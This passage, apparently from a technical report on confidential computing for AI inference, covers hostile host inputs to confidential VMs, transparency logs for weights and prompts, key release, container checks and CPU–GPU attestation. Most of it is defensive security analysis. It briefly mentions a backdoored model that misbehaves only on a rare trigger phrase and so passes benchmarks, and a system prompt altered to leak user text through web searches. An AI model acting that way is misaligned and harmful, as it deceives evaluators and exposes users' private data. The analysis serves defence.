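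- A boot-only channel transfers files that never need updating, such as the transparency proofs for the CVM itself. It closes before the CVM receives any client's request.
- A channel called TEE Secure Analysis (TSA) stays open for the CVM's whole life. It transfers files that need refreshing, such as the revocation list, which names software and other items that clients should no longer accept.

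Meta can't simply close the TSA channel too, because each signature on the revocation list expires after 24 hours. Either the program that uses a file or the TSA service validates the file before copying it into the CVM's memory.

Closing the boot channel early shortens the time in which a host can misuse it, but a successful attack during that time can still affect everything that follows. The settings file in TOB-WAPI-13 was boot-time input, and a library loaded that way could have still been running when the first user's messages arrived. Leaving the channel open also lets the host choose when to attack. In the working day described earlier, the verifier accepted the report at 14:01 and the client kept sending requests until 17:00. A malicious file that got past validation at 15:00 would affect requests the client sent after it had finished checking.

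Contrast had a flaw of this kind. An agent inside its CVM accepts commands from the host, and a policy limits what those commands may do. GitLab's *Contras Affected by CopyFile Policy Subversion via Symlinks* (2026) reports that the policy did not properly check requests to copy files. A process on the host could use symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, to write anywhere in the CVM's root file system. The advisory says this "amounts to a full guest takeover". Edgeless fixed the flaw in version 1.19.1, but a copy of the advisory at CVELogic warns that content from the host generally remains untrustworthy.

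### Remove it, measure it, validate it or confine it

A designer can remove the input, measure it, validate it before use, or confine what it can do. The table applies these responses to the four cases.

| Input | Remove | Measure | Validate | Confine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment settings | Works for values that never change | Awkward if values differ between machines | Meta's repair | Could limit the service's rights |
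| ACPI tables | Loses GPUs and extra processors | Meta's repair | Hard, because they contain programs | Contrast's repair on SEV-SNP |
| LUKS2 header | Means giving up the host's disk | Impractical, because each volume has its own header | Refuse null algorithms and unexpected settings | Doesn't help, because the data is written in readable form |
| Files copied while the CVM runs | Works if the service needs no updates | Too late for the launch measurement | Contrast's repair | Could restrict where files may go |

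Removing an input is the most reliable response when the CVM doesn't need it, because nothing is left to check. Meta removed the network interfaces from its CVM, and traffic now passes through a few controlled paths. The audit also found that a hostile hypervisor could expose unneeded input/output ports to the CVM, and Meta's kernel now permits only listed port numbers.

Removing the ACPI tables would disable too much functionality. Meyer explains that a CVM without them fails to recognise multiple processors, interrupt controllers and devices on the PCI bus. GPUs connect through that bus, so this alone would rule out removal for an AI service. A designer could build fixed tables into the firmware instead, but the CVM could then no longer use resources that the host assigns dynamically, which Contrast relies on.

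Validation suits data with a simple, predictable form. An environment variable is a short piece of text, so Meta could specify exactly which values it accepts. A LUKS2 header is more complicated, but a CVM can still accept only one algorithm and one layout. The CVM has to check a copy of the header in private memory and use that same copy to open the disk, because the host could change the header on the disk after the check.

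AML bytecode is much harder to validate. It is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation, so no general procedure can predict what every AML program will do. A checker could accept only a narrow set of known programs, but that is close to comparing hashes. Validation code can also contain bugs, as Contrast's copying policy did.

### Who judges a measured table?

According to the audit report, AMD recommended solving the ACPI problem by measuring the tables with a virtual TPM (vTPM) inside the CVM. Meta chose a method that needs no vTPM. Hess and colleagues report that Meta's custom bootloader checks the table it receives from QEMU against an expected digest, and that the launch measurement includes this digest. The same method protects the kernel.

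If the host swaps only the table, the launch measurement stays the same, and the CVM's safety depends on the bootloader refusing to continue. The Trail of Bits summary simplifies this to a claim that any tampering with the tables will change the measurement.

Meta's October 2026 white paper is vaguer. It mentions modifications to the bootloader "to add checks against ACPI table corruption", but it lists only the firmware, kernel, initrd and kernel command line in the launch measurement, not the tables. The checks could compare a table with a fixed digest, or they could test whether it is well formed, a test that a carefully written malicious table would pass.

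The accounts agree if the measured firmware stores the expected digest. This is the more likely reading, because Trail of Bits reviewed the change itself. But a reader couldn't conclude from Meta's description of the boot process alone that the client's check covers the tables. The audit report also leaves a smaller doubt, because AML can appear in a machine's main table or in secondary tables, and the report mentions only the digest of a secondary table.

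A more basic objection to measurement, from Takekoshi and colleagues, is that somebody has to audit the tables from an untrusted cloud, and it isn't clear who would do this or how. A measurement shows which table the CVM received, but not whether that table is safe.

Meyer considered two ways for a verifier to judge the tables. It could keep a reference value for every legitimate version. But QEMU generates the tables from the number of processors, the amount of memory and the devices, so the list would grow with every configuration, and somebody would have to audit each entry. Alternatively, the CVM could send the tables with their measurement, and the verifier could parse and interpret them. This would be more transparent, but the verifier would then have to judge bytecode.

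Meta is in an easier position because it controls its own servers and can settle on a small number of configurations. It publishes the digests in a transparency log, so it can't secretly give one user's CVM a special table. But outsiders can't tell from a digest what a table does. Meta keeps the table and the QEMU command that produced it private, and the auditors recommended publishing both so that researchers could generate the table independently and compare the result. Otherwise the log proves only that Meta committed to some table, which matters because the system is meant to resist attackers who include Meta's own staff.

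On Intel TDX, the OVMF firmware already measures the tables by recording their contents in RTMR0, one of the runtime measurement registers. GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) dates Edgeless's advisory on BadAML to 26 March 2026. A fuller copy of the advisory, at the security vendor Corgea, lists only Contrast's SEV-SNP platforms as affected.

This is compatible with the claim that BadAML works regardless of hardware. A TDX CVM with an unprotected kernel would also run the malicious bytecode, but RTMR0 would then hold an unexpected value. As with any measured boot, this protects a client only if the verifier checks that register and refuses to proceed on a mismatch.

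### Confining the bytecode

BadAML proposes a defence that does not require anyone to judge the ACPI tables. Its AML sandbox lets the bytecode run but restricts the memory it can reach. A CVM has private pages, which the processor encrypts, and shared pages, which stay unencrypted so that the CVM can exchange data with devices and the host. The CVM's page tables mark each page as private or shared. Each time an AML program tries to read or write memory, the sandbox checks this mark and allows access only to shared pages.

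The rule works without anyone having to decide whether a particular table is malicious, because it matches the boundary the hardware already enforces. The host can read and write shared pages anyway, so bytecode confined to them gives an attacker no new access to memory.

A rule this strict could have broken legitimate tables. Takekoshi and colleagues tested the sandbox on 18 configurations of cloud CVMs from AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle. These included Linux and Windows, and both SEV-SNP and TDX. The sandbox stopped the attacks, and the legitimate AML code accessed only unencrypted memory. These results cover the major commercial services, but they don't rule out a table elsewhere that needs private memory.

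The sandbox made each AML memory access take 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows. These figures apply only to the accesses themselves, which are few and occur mostly at boot. If a Windows CVM spent 10 milliseconds on them (an invented figure), the sandbox would add about 8 milliseconds to its boot time. The researchers call the overhead practically negligible, which seems fair.

Installing the sandbox may be harder than running it. On Linux, the researchers changed the interpreter's source code with 396 lines of C. On Windows, they had to patch the compiled interpreter, and a customer would probably struggle to maintain that patch through Microsoft's updates.

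Edgeless built a similar sandbox into the Linux kernel that Contrast uses. The advisory copied by Corgea claims this fully mitigates the attack, because an attacker's AML code can still run but can't read or change private memory. A client benefits only if the CVM runs the patched kernel, so verifiers have to stop accepting measurements of older Contrast releases on SEV-SNP.

The claim of completeness applies to BadAML, but a host can still describe false devices to a sandboxed kernel, whose drivers then have to handle whatever those devices send. Hess and colleagues recommend removing unnecessary kernel modules and keeping a list of trusted devices. They point to a version of Linux for TDX that checks such a list when it discovers devices through ACPI or on the PCI bus.

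Before the attack, Biesheuvel (2020), in *arm64/acpi*, proposed barring AML from the kernel's memory on Arm machines. In April 2026, Foing, in *ACPI*, submitted a patch that would add a guard to the standard Linux kernel for both SEV-SNP and TDX. Like the sandbox, the guard looks up whether a page is private and refuses access if it is. It also refuses access if the lookup fails. In June 2026, an archive of the kernel mailing list showed no reply to the patch and no sign that the maintainers had merged it. Without such a guard in the standard kernel, each vendor that runs Linux on SEV-SNP has to add its own, as Edgeless did, or check the tables before the kernel uses them.

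## How are model weights, prompts and containers verified after launch?

Even a CVM that withstands hostile input from its host has to fetch most of the AI service after it starts. Weights are loaded late partly because they are far too large to measure at every boot. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of mid-2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, and a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Prompts are small, but operators change them often and don't want to rebuild an operating system each time. Containers follow their own release schedule. Meta, for example, builds, tests and publishes its containers separately from the base image, so it can fix the inference server without releasing a new kernel.

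A launch measurement can't cover files chosen after launch, so designers put a program in the measured part of the system to check later files and accept or refuse them. The value of the resulting evidence depends on where the program gets its list of acceptable files and who else can see that list.

### Meta's package loader and artifact log

Meta uses "artifact" for any security-relevant file that Private Processing loads, such as a container, a model or a system prompt. It describes the following steps from an artifact's release to a client's check.

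1. Meta archives the artifact and sends its digest to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that keeps the log.
2. Cloudflare records the digest with a timestamp and a serial number, called an epoch, and returns a signature. This signed record is the artifact's transparency proof.
3. Before a CVM starts, the host places the artifact in a shared folder, along with its proof and a manifest that lists package names, versions and expected digests. A container has one digest for its image and another for its configuration.
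4. The package loader copies the artifact into the CVM, out of the host's reach, then hashes the copy and compares the result with the manifest and the proof.
5. If everything matches, the loader starts the container. Loading a different version requires a reset of the CVM.
6. When a client connects, the attestation agent gathers the proofs, the client's nonce and the processor's certificates into an attestation bundle.
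7. The AMD Secure Processor signs a report that includes digests of the bundle and of the connection's public key.
8. The client checks the report and the proofs against a policy built into the app.

Each kind of artifact has its own label, called a namespace. For example, prod.pc.orchestrator.prompt labels the prompts of the orchestrator, the service that receives users' requests. The client's policy lists trusted namespaces and required artifacts. Without these labels, a host could offer a properly logged file in the wrong role, such as an old test container in place of the production one.

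The client accepts any digest that Cloudflare has signed in the right namespace, provided the entry has not expired and Meta has not revoked it, so it doesn't need its own list of approved containers. Acceptance therefore means that Meta published the artifact's digest, but it doesn't mean that anyone outside Meta examined the artifact.

The Secure Processor signs the digest of the bundle without checking whether the listed artifacts are the ones in use. The package loader and the attestation agent do that check. The launch digest covers both through the root file system, so an attacker can't replace the agent without changing the launch digest. But an attacker who took over the approved agent while it was running could make it list the approved prompt and load a different one.

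### What the log proves, and who can look inside

Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries in pairs until one hash remains. This lets the log's keeper prove that an entry is in the log and that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Meta uses "a simple log maintained by a third party" instead of a Merkle tree, according to a footnote in its white paper.

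The client therefore checks only Cloudflare's signature, and relies on Cloudflare to publish every entry it signs and never remove one. The epoch number rises by one with each signature, so an outsider who downloads entries 501, 502 and 504 can tell that 503 is missing. But if Cloudflare, or a thief with its signing key, signed two different artifacts as 503 and published only one, a client that received the other would accept it. A user could expose this by exporting a WhatsApp report containing the artifact digests, signature and epoch, and comparing it with the public log. These reports are off by default. The arrangement still protects users against Meta acting alone, which is its main purpose.

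The log contains digests, so outsiders need the files themselves to learn anything about their contents. Meta sorts its artifacts into five types.

| Artifact type | Example | Can outside researchers inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Binaries | Base CVM image, containers | Yes |
| Revocation lists | The current list | Yes |
| Authorised host identities | Certificates for Meta's processors | Yes |
| Models | The language model's weights | No |
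| System prompts | The orchestrator's prompts | No |

Meta releases these artifacts to "eligible researchers", but it can delay releasing one that contains a security fix another company shared in confidence. Such delays typically last up to 90 days and sometimes longer, so a digest can be in use for months before outsiders see the file it was computed from.

Meta doesn't allow anything private to contain code, binaries or executables. It also loads models in a format that holds only weights, so that opening a model file can't run a program hidden in it. A few namespaces don't fit the five types, though. One holds an "LLM runtime kernel cache". If this contains compiled GPU routines, as it probably does given its name, it would have to be open to inspection under Meta's rule, but the white paper doesn't assign it to a type.

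### Releasing the key to the weights

A log lets a client check which weights a CVM loaded, but it doesn't keep them secret, so the model owner encrypts the weights and ensures that only an approved CVM gets the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a key management system, a server that uses keys on behalf of others and never releases its own. In their usual design, one key encrypts the weights and a second key, which stays in the server, encrypts the first. The encrypted weights can then be stored in ordinary cloud storage.

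When a CVM needs the weights, it binds a temporary public key to its attestation report, much as it does for a client's connection. It sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key server. The server verifies the report, decrypts the data key and re-encrypts it so that only this CVM can read it.

NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, part of a reference architecture for confidential AI services, divides this work among four components: a verifier, a key broker, a store of reference values and a store of encrypted models. The verifier checks evidence from the processor, the GPU, the virtual machine and the firmware. The broker then needs the identities of the requested secret and the requester, the measurements the policy allows, and the method for delivering the key. Each decision produces a record containing the key ID, request ID and policy version,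 but no keys, prompts or model data. Besides encryption, NVIDIA requires a digest and a signature or record of origin for the model file. This is sensible because having the right key does not by itself prove that the confidential virtual machine (CVM) received the right version of the model.

The location of the key server affects who can get around it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

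- **The cloud provider's own key service** is the most convenient, and some of these services can check attestation reports already. But anyone who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the policy, grant themselves access and decrypt the weights without a CVM.
- **A server that the model owner runs** removes that risk. The owner then has to secure the server and its network connection, and write code that verifies attestation reports correctly.
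- **A key service inside the TEE** keeps the key in protected memory from the moment it is generated. It is hard to build, partly because some TEEs have no lasting storage. The RAND Corporation's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require it.

For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key server offline except when an approved CVM needs to decrypt the weights.

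These protections apply only until the key server releases the data key. After that, the key and the decrypted weights are in the CVM's memory, and the server can refuse further requests but can't recall the key. If an attacker then exploits a bug in the inference server, the release policy offers no protection. An attacker who has already copied the encrypted weights from storage might need only one brief intrusion to steal the data key, which would let them decrypt their copy anywhere. Replacing the key later would protect new copies but not the stolen one.

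Key release also does not protect copies that were never encrypted. Training usually leaves unencrypted weights on the owner's machines, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying those copies or carrying out the final stages of training in a TEE. Encryption does not prevent customers from learning a good deal about a model by querying it.

### Which containers may join a cluster?

Larger services run containers on many machines, often using Kubernetes to manage them. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and its control plane decides where each pod runs. On a managed cloud service, the provider operates the control plane, so an attacker who controls it could make a machine start a spying container next to the approved one.

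Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, describe an architecture in which CVMs can refuse such orders. If a whole machine is one CVM, a plug-in on that machine intercepts every request to start a container. It looks up the image's digest in a signed list and blocks the container if the digest isn't there. By default, however, each pod has its own CVM. The host then can't see which image the pod downloads, so the check has to happen in the pod. There are three ways to set it up:

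- The pod's measured configuration contains a list of permitted digests. This gives the strongest guarantee, but every change to the list produces a new launch measurement.
- The measured configuration contains a customer's public key, and the pod accepts any image that the customer has signed. The customer can update its containers without changing the measurement.
- The image is encrypted, and only approved pods can obtain the key. This keeps the image secret, but it doesn't prove to a verifier which image is running.

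Each pod also needs a certificate before it can exchange traffic with the others. An attested service checks the pod's evidence before issuing the certificate and again at each renewal, every few hours. The same service allows a model-weight key to be released only if the CVM measurement and container digest are approved and a policy permits the workload to have that key. In the preferred mode, the customer's server encrypts the key directly to the pod, so the certificate service cannot read it. In the fallback mode, the key is briefly readable in the service's protected memory.

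The paper gives estimates instead of test results. A pod with its own CVM needs a few hundred megabytes of extra memory before the workload starts, and creating a new cloud CVM for it takes tens of seconds. Asad and colleagues say that only a few workloads used the first two ways of checking images.

The paper is inconsistent about who controls the list of permitted images. In one part, the operator signs it, but in another, only Kettle, the project's attested build system, has the signing key, and the operator can't substitute a different list. This matters because the operator's own staff are among the suspected attackers. If the operator signs the list, a dishonest employee could approve a harmful image, and users would depend on someone noticing. The certificate service publishes the current and previous lists, but a complete public history is future work.

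As the paper describes it, the check on each machine also covers only the image's digest. A Kubernetes request to start a container normally includes a command and environment variables as well. The settings file in Private Processing showed how an approved program can load hostile code through such a variable, which an image digest would not reveal. Meta's separate digest for the container configuration addresses this.

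### Measuring the application separately

An administrator may not need a new container, because Kubernetes has a standard command that opens a shell in one already running. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that an administrator could use this command to enter a CVM and read sensitive data. The list of control-plane attacks in *C8s* doesn't include this one, and an image check wouldn't stop it, because the container has already passed that check.

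EnclaveX attests the application separately and withholds its secrets until the application passes. A configuration service, which runs in its own TEE, first receives evidence about the CVM and its GPU. If the service accepts the evidence, it gives a signing key to a module in the CVM's kernel. The module then hashes the AI application and signs the result. If the hash matches the user's policy, the service sends the decryption keys to the application itself. A shell that an administrator opens in the CVM is a different process, so it never receives the keys. The kernel also blocks memory dumps, so the administrator can't copy the keys out of the application's memory.

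This last protection is weaker than the separation between a CVM and its host. In the tested set-up, Schambach and colleagues relied on the CVM's memory encryption and did not encrypt the application's memory a second time. Only the CVM's kernel, not the hardware, therefore separates the administrator's shell from the application. An administrator who found a flaw in that kernel might still reach the keys. The evaluation measured speed and did not test such an attack.

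Attesting the CVM and an NVIDIA H200 GPU took 1.1611 seconds on average over 100 runs, and attesting the application added 0.0147 seconds. The second figure warrants caution. Its standard deviation was 0.1508 seconds, about ten times the average. The test application only exited, so hashing a real inference server would take longer. The team also installed the signing key by hand and skipped part of the verification, because the pre-production processor used a different root key and the verifier didn't recognise some of the GPU's measurements.

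EnclaveX itself had no measurable effect on the speed of a small language model. Running the CVM and GPU in confidential mode reduced throughput by 35.0–62.8% compared with an ordinary virtual machine, with the smallest loss at the largest batch size. Asad and Grunseid measured a far smaller loss on newer, well-configured GPUs, so the slowdown depends heavily on the hardware and settings.

### Same file, unknown behaviour

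All of these systems compare digests, which shows only whether two files are identical, not what a file does or how much the two differ.

Quantisation illustrates this limit. It stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and usually speeds up the model. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes with 16-bit weights and 8 with 8-bit weights. The two versions may answer most questions alike, but their digests are as different as those of two unrelated models. Changing a single weight would alter the digest just as much.

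Suppose a safety team tests the 16-bit version of a model, whose digest is A, and the operator then serves the 8-bit version, whose digest is B. A verifier whose list of approved digests contains only A should reject the service, even if the quantised model is safe. If the operator adds B to the list, the verifier will accept the service, but the team's test results still apply to A. Quantisation may have weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, and comparing the two digests can't show whether it did.

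Changing the system prompt changes its digest but not the digests of the weights, containers or base image. In Meta's system, the prompt is private, so outsiders can see that it changed but not whether someone corrected a typo or gave the model a new instruction.

Web search shows why this could affect privacy as well as answer quality. When a user's question needs current information, a model inside Private Processing writes a search query, and the CVM sends it unencrypted to Meta's infrastructure and on to a search provider. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each user prompt to five queries. It also relies on the model and its prompts to include no more of the user's text than necessary. If a new system prompt told the model to copy as much of the user's message as possible into its searches, up to 500 characters could leave the CVM for each user prompt while every container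 still matched its approved digest.

The client would accept this prompt if Meta had logged it. The user could still notice, because WhatsApp displays the exact search queries, and could turn off web search. Meta also keeps the queries separate from the user's identity. But these safeguards come from the design of the app and the service. The prompt's digest would only show that Meta had introduced a new prompt, and perhaps deter Meta from giving a special one to a single user.

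### Attesting an operation instead of a file

Property attestation provides evidence of what someone did with a model or dataset, such as training, quantising or testing it. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a property attestation system for large generative models, built using Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. A confidential virtual machine measures an operation, its inputs and its outputs, and includes these measurements in a signed TDX quote, along with evidence from the GPU. A customer or regulator can examine the quote later without seeing the weights or the data.

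For the quantised model, the evidence would show that a particular program produced B from A. The verifier could then rule out that the operator had substituted an unrelated model.

Training data are harder to measure. A large dataset may not fit in protected memory (the Pile, a text collection, exceeds 800 gigabytes), so it stays on a disk that the host can alter at any time. Training programs also read the records in random order, and the extend rule described earlier would give a different value for each order. *PAL*M* instead uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. A toy version adds the records' digests and keeps the last three digits of the sum. Records with digests 412, 87 and 655 give 154 in any order, while changing 87 to 88 gives 155. A real multiset hash also makes it impractical to find a different set of records with the same result. The CVM measures each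 record as it reads it, so the host gains nothing by altering the disk after an earlier check.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. They checked a formal model of the protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on security protocols, and found that the protocol's guarantees held. That analysis assumes the processor and GPU hardware can be trusted, and it excludes physical attacks and side channels.

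Knowing that B came from A doesn't reveal how B behaves, so someone still has to test B. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose running safety benchmarks inside a TEE. The model provider can keep its weights secret from the auditor, who can keep the test questions secret from the provider. The signed result links a score to the exact model that produced it, and a user can later check that a service runs the same model. They tested a prototype with typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1. *PAL*M* also includes model evaluation, so both approaches could support the same kind of claim.

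This improves on a digest alone because the user learns something about the model's behaviour without having to trust the provider's account of the test. But the result applies only to the combination of model, prompt and settings that the auditor tested. If the auditor used no system prompt and the service adds one, the model's digest will still match, even though the answers may be very different. The evidence should therefore also cover the prompt and the main settings. A benchmark also has a limited number of questions, so a model trained to misbehave only when a rare phrase appears could get a perfect score.

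### Connecting a digest to source code

Code is easier to judge than weights because people can read its source. But reading the source helps an outsider only if a reproducible build connects it to the digest in the attestation.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide a typical build into compiling the program, assembling the container image and packaging the result for the TEE. All three steps must be reproducible. If the last step inserts the current time into the image, two builds of the same code will have different digests, and an outsider can't tell this harmless difference from a back door. Nor can one interested party be relied on to build the program and vouch for it, because a model owner could add code that leaks users' data and a service provider could add code that leaks the weights.

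The audit of Private Processing raised this issue as TOB-WAPI-18, one of the two high-severity findings that Meta only partly resolved. Without a reproducible build, a WhatsApp user cannot independently match the source code the auditors reviewed to the digest of the CVM that answers a request.

Meta promises to release binaries that correspond to the log entries. Researchers can hash such a binary, match it to the log and reverse-engineer it to see what it does. This is valuable because they are studying the program that actually runs. But the work is slow, and a small, deliberate flaw is much harder to find in compiled code than in source. Meta builds its CVMs in restricted environments and requires more than one person to review changes, but outsiders can't verify either claim.

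Kettle, the build system that *C8s* relies on, offers a partial alternative. It compiles the software inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a report linking the source code and its dependencies to the finished image. Asad and colleagues leave the details to a separate paper. Outsiders don't need to repeat the build, but they have to trust the build tools inside the TEE and the hardware that signed the report. If an attacker tampered with the compiler before it entered the approved build environment, Kettle would produce a harmful image with a valid report. Independent rebuilding could expose the tampering if at least one person used a clean compiler.

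Neither method works as well for weights. Their closest equivalent to source code is the training data and training program, which companies usually keep secret. Even with access to both, almost nobody could afford to retrain a large model to compare digests. An attested training run could show which data and program produced the weights, but a reader still couldn't predict the model's behaviour from that data and program as a programmer can follow source code.

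## Do an attested processor and an attested GPU make an attested system?

The evidence discussed so far comes from the processor, but the GPU that runs the model also handles the user's text in readable form, so a client needs evidence about both devices. Composite attestation means judging evidence from several components, such as a CVM and its GPUs, together.

Suppose a verifier receives two valid reports. One shows that a genuine processor started a CVM with the approved measurement, and the other shows that a genuine GPU runs approved firmware. Three claims that matter to the client still don't follow:

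- this CVM is using this GPU;
- both reports describe the present state of the devices;
- data travels between the two devices under keys that nobody else holds.

A cloud operator may own thousands of genuine GPUs, and any of them can sign a valid report. Checking the processor's and GPU's reports more strictly doesn't show that the two devices are connected, because neither report contains information about the connection unless someone adds it.

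### What a GPU's report covers

NVIDIA publishes little about how its confidential GPUs work inside. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of this for the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (MLSys 2026). They added tracing code to the open-source parts of the driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique secret in its fuses. At boot, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports. A program in the CVM then checks the GPU as follows.

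1. It collects five certificates that link the signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so a compromised driver can't supply a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
3. It fetches the report and checks the signature. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A further block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's boot firmware.
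4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the records.
5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state.

The records describe only the device. Weights, GPU programs and users' data arrive later, through the driver, so a GPU running the approved model has the same measurements as one running a different model. The report also can't show which process in the CVM is using the GPU.

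The report doesn't verify the driver either, even though it identifies the driver's version. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of confidential GPUs on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, explains why. The driver carries firmware for the GPU's internal processors, and the GPU measures that firmware as it loads. But the driver itself runs in the CVM's kernel, and nothing on the GPU measures it. A modified driver could therefore load genuine firmware and still obtain a report that passes verification. CENSUS concludes that the CPU's attestation evidence has to cover the driver, for example through dm-verity.

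CENSUS installed its own GPU driver with a script that ran at the CVM's first boot. A driver installed this way needs a separate measurement because the kernel's measurement doesn't cover it.

### The session between the driver and the GPU

The driver matters because it is one end of the encrypted connection to the GPU. On the H100, the two ends set up this connection with SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys.

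1. The driver opens an SPDM session with the GPU's control processor, and the two agree on a master secret.
2. Each side derives the same 44 keys from that secret. Six protect traffic with the control processor, six protect traffic with a security processor, and 32 protect the eight copy engines, which move data in bulk. CENSUS also counted 44 keys in use.
3. To send data, software in the CVM encrypts it and puts it in a staging buffer, a region of shared memory that the host can read.
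4. A copy engine fetches the encrypted data, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into protected GPU memory. Results come back the same way under a different key.
5. Each side advances a counter with every message, so the GPU rejects an old message that the host sends again.

The GPU also blocks the ordinary ways a host reads its registers and memory. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space, four bytes at a time. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of these registers do, and the researchers asked the company to explain why they must stay readable.

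The session protects data from the host, but not from an attacker who controls the driver, because the driver is one of the session's endpoints and holds its keys. Such an attack doesn't change the GPU's report.

### Four conditions for a sound composite

The three missing claims and the role of the driver lead to four conditions. A verifier can treat two reports as evidence about one system if all of them hold:

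- Both reports answer a fresh nonce, either the same one or one that measured code generated for this check. Otherwise, the host could replay an old report.
- One device's report contains a digest of the other's evidence, or measured code in the CVM collects and checks the GPU's evidence itself.
- The session that carries the data ends in the measured driver on one side and, on the other, in the GPU that signed the report.
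- The verifier's policy allows this combination of CVM image, driver, GPU firmware and operating mode.

A CVM can meet the digest condition with the block of data it adds to its own report:

report data = H(nonce ‖ public key ‖ H(GPU report))

The processor signs this digest, so nobody can swap the GPU's report afterwards without causing a mismatch. But the signature doesn't show where the CVM's software got the report. The digest is useful only if the launch and boot evidence shows that the software accepts reports from its own GPU and nowhere else.

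The policy condition is necessary because parts that are fine separately may not work together. CENSUS found that a driver newer than the one in NVIDIA's deployment guide crashed the CVM's kernel. That affected only stability, but operating modes affect security directly. For example, linking several H100s to one CVM requires a special mode that protects less of the traffic, as described below, and needs minimum versions of the VBIOS, the driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software.

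### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Suppose an operator wants to read users' data. Server A runs the approved CVM and contains GPU X, which the operator controls. Server B contains GPU Y, which is genuine and fully updated. The operator wants the client to believe that the CVM is using Y.

The operator could do this in two ways. The host could wait until the CVM produces its report and then add Y's report to the package sent to the verifier. Or X could be a fake device that forwards every attestation request to Y and returns Y's answers to the CVM.

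| Check | Host adds Y's report | False GPU relays Y's report |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's signature and reference values | Passes | Passes |
| Fresh nonce | Passes, because the host can send the nonce to Y | Passes, because X can send the nonce to Y |
| Allowed combination | Passes | Passes |
| Digest of the GPU's report in the CVM's report | Fails | Passes, because the CVM received Y's report |
| Session key exchange authenticated by the GPU in the report | Doesn't apply, because the CVM never sees Y's report | Fails, because X lacks Y's private key |

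A fresh nonce stops the operator from replaying a recorded report, but not from relaying the new request to Y, a working GPU that can answer it at any time. The digest detects a host that adds a report later. Only the session check detects the relay, because X has to complete the key exchange itself to read the data, and it can't authenticate as Y. An attacker who had stolen Y's signing key could pass this check too.

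The check works only if software in the CVM compares the two identities. Gu and colleagues describe the key agreement and the attestation as separate steps, so the measured code has to confirm that the same GPU took part in both.

An inventory would be a weaker defence. Intel's attestation service returns an identifier for the processor platform and one for each GPU, so a verifier could look up whether Y belongs in server A. But the list would normally come from the operator, and it wouldn't show where the CVM sends its data.

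### Three ways to join the evidence

In Meta's Private Processing, the CVM checks its own GPU during boot. It fetches the GPU's signed report and compares it with NVIDIA's reference values, which the host supplies. The host can supply these values safely as long as the CVM verifies NVIDIA's signature on them. The checking code also contains the versions that Meta permits for the VBIOS and for the switches that connect GPUs. If any check fails, the CVM shuts down.

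The client never sees a GPU report in this design. It verifies the CVM's measurement, which covers the code that checks the GPU, and infers that a running CVM must have accepted its GPU. This is a strong form of binding, since the same measured system checks the GPU and sends it data. The drawback is that the GPU check dates from the last boot, while the processor's report is fresh because it includes the client's nonce. Meta says it reboots all its CVMs regularly but doesn't give an interval.

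Intel (2026) describes a different design in the documentation for its Trust Authority, an online verification service. Software in the CVM collects a TDX quote and separate evidence from up to eight GPUs, and sends both to Intel. Intel verifies the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service. The client receives one signed token with both results. The client can see each GPU's firmware version, driver version and debug status, and can reject a single GPU that fails.

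The token reports both results but doesn't connect the devices. Intel calls the two sets of evidence independent. In its sample token, the CVM added a nonce and a public key to its quote, but no digest of the GPU evidence. Intel also allows the GPU to be in a remote server, provided the driver runs on the same server as the GPU. A passing token alone therefore can't establish that the CVM and the GPU share a machine. The client has to infer the connection from the software in the CVM, by checking the TDX measurements for the driver and the program that collected the evidence.

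An outside verifier is also another thing to trust. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token. A local verifier can replace the call to that service, but it still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and revocation checks. CENSUS advises clients to compare the token with the original quote, because otherwise they are trusting Intel's service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found and reported a bug in the service that wasn't malicious but showed the risk was real.

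Intel's combined method didn't work on Google Cloud when CENSUS ran its tests in April 2025, so the researchers linked the processor and GPU attestations themselves. The client verified a TDX quote containing its nonce and the hash of a certificate, then opened an encrypted connection to the server holding that certificate inside the CVM. The server then checked that the GPU was in confidential mode and ready for work, attested it with a second nonce and returned NVIDIA's token over this connection. The client uploaded its workload only after these steps.

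The GPU token arrives over a connection that ends in the CVM, which ties the token to the CVM. But the client didn't choose the second nonce, so it has to trust the server to have generated a fresh one. The client also relies on the driver for the path to the GPU.

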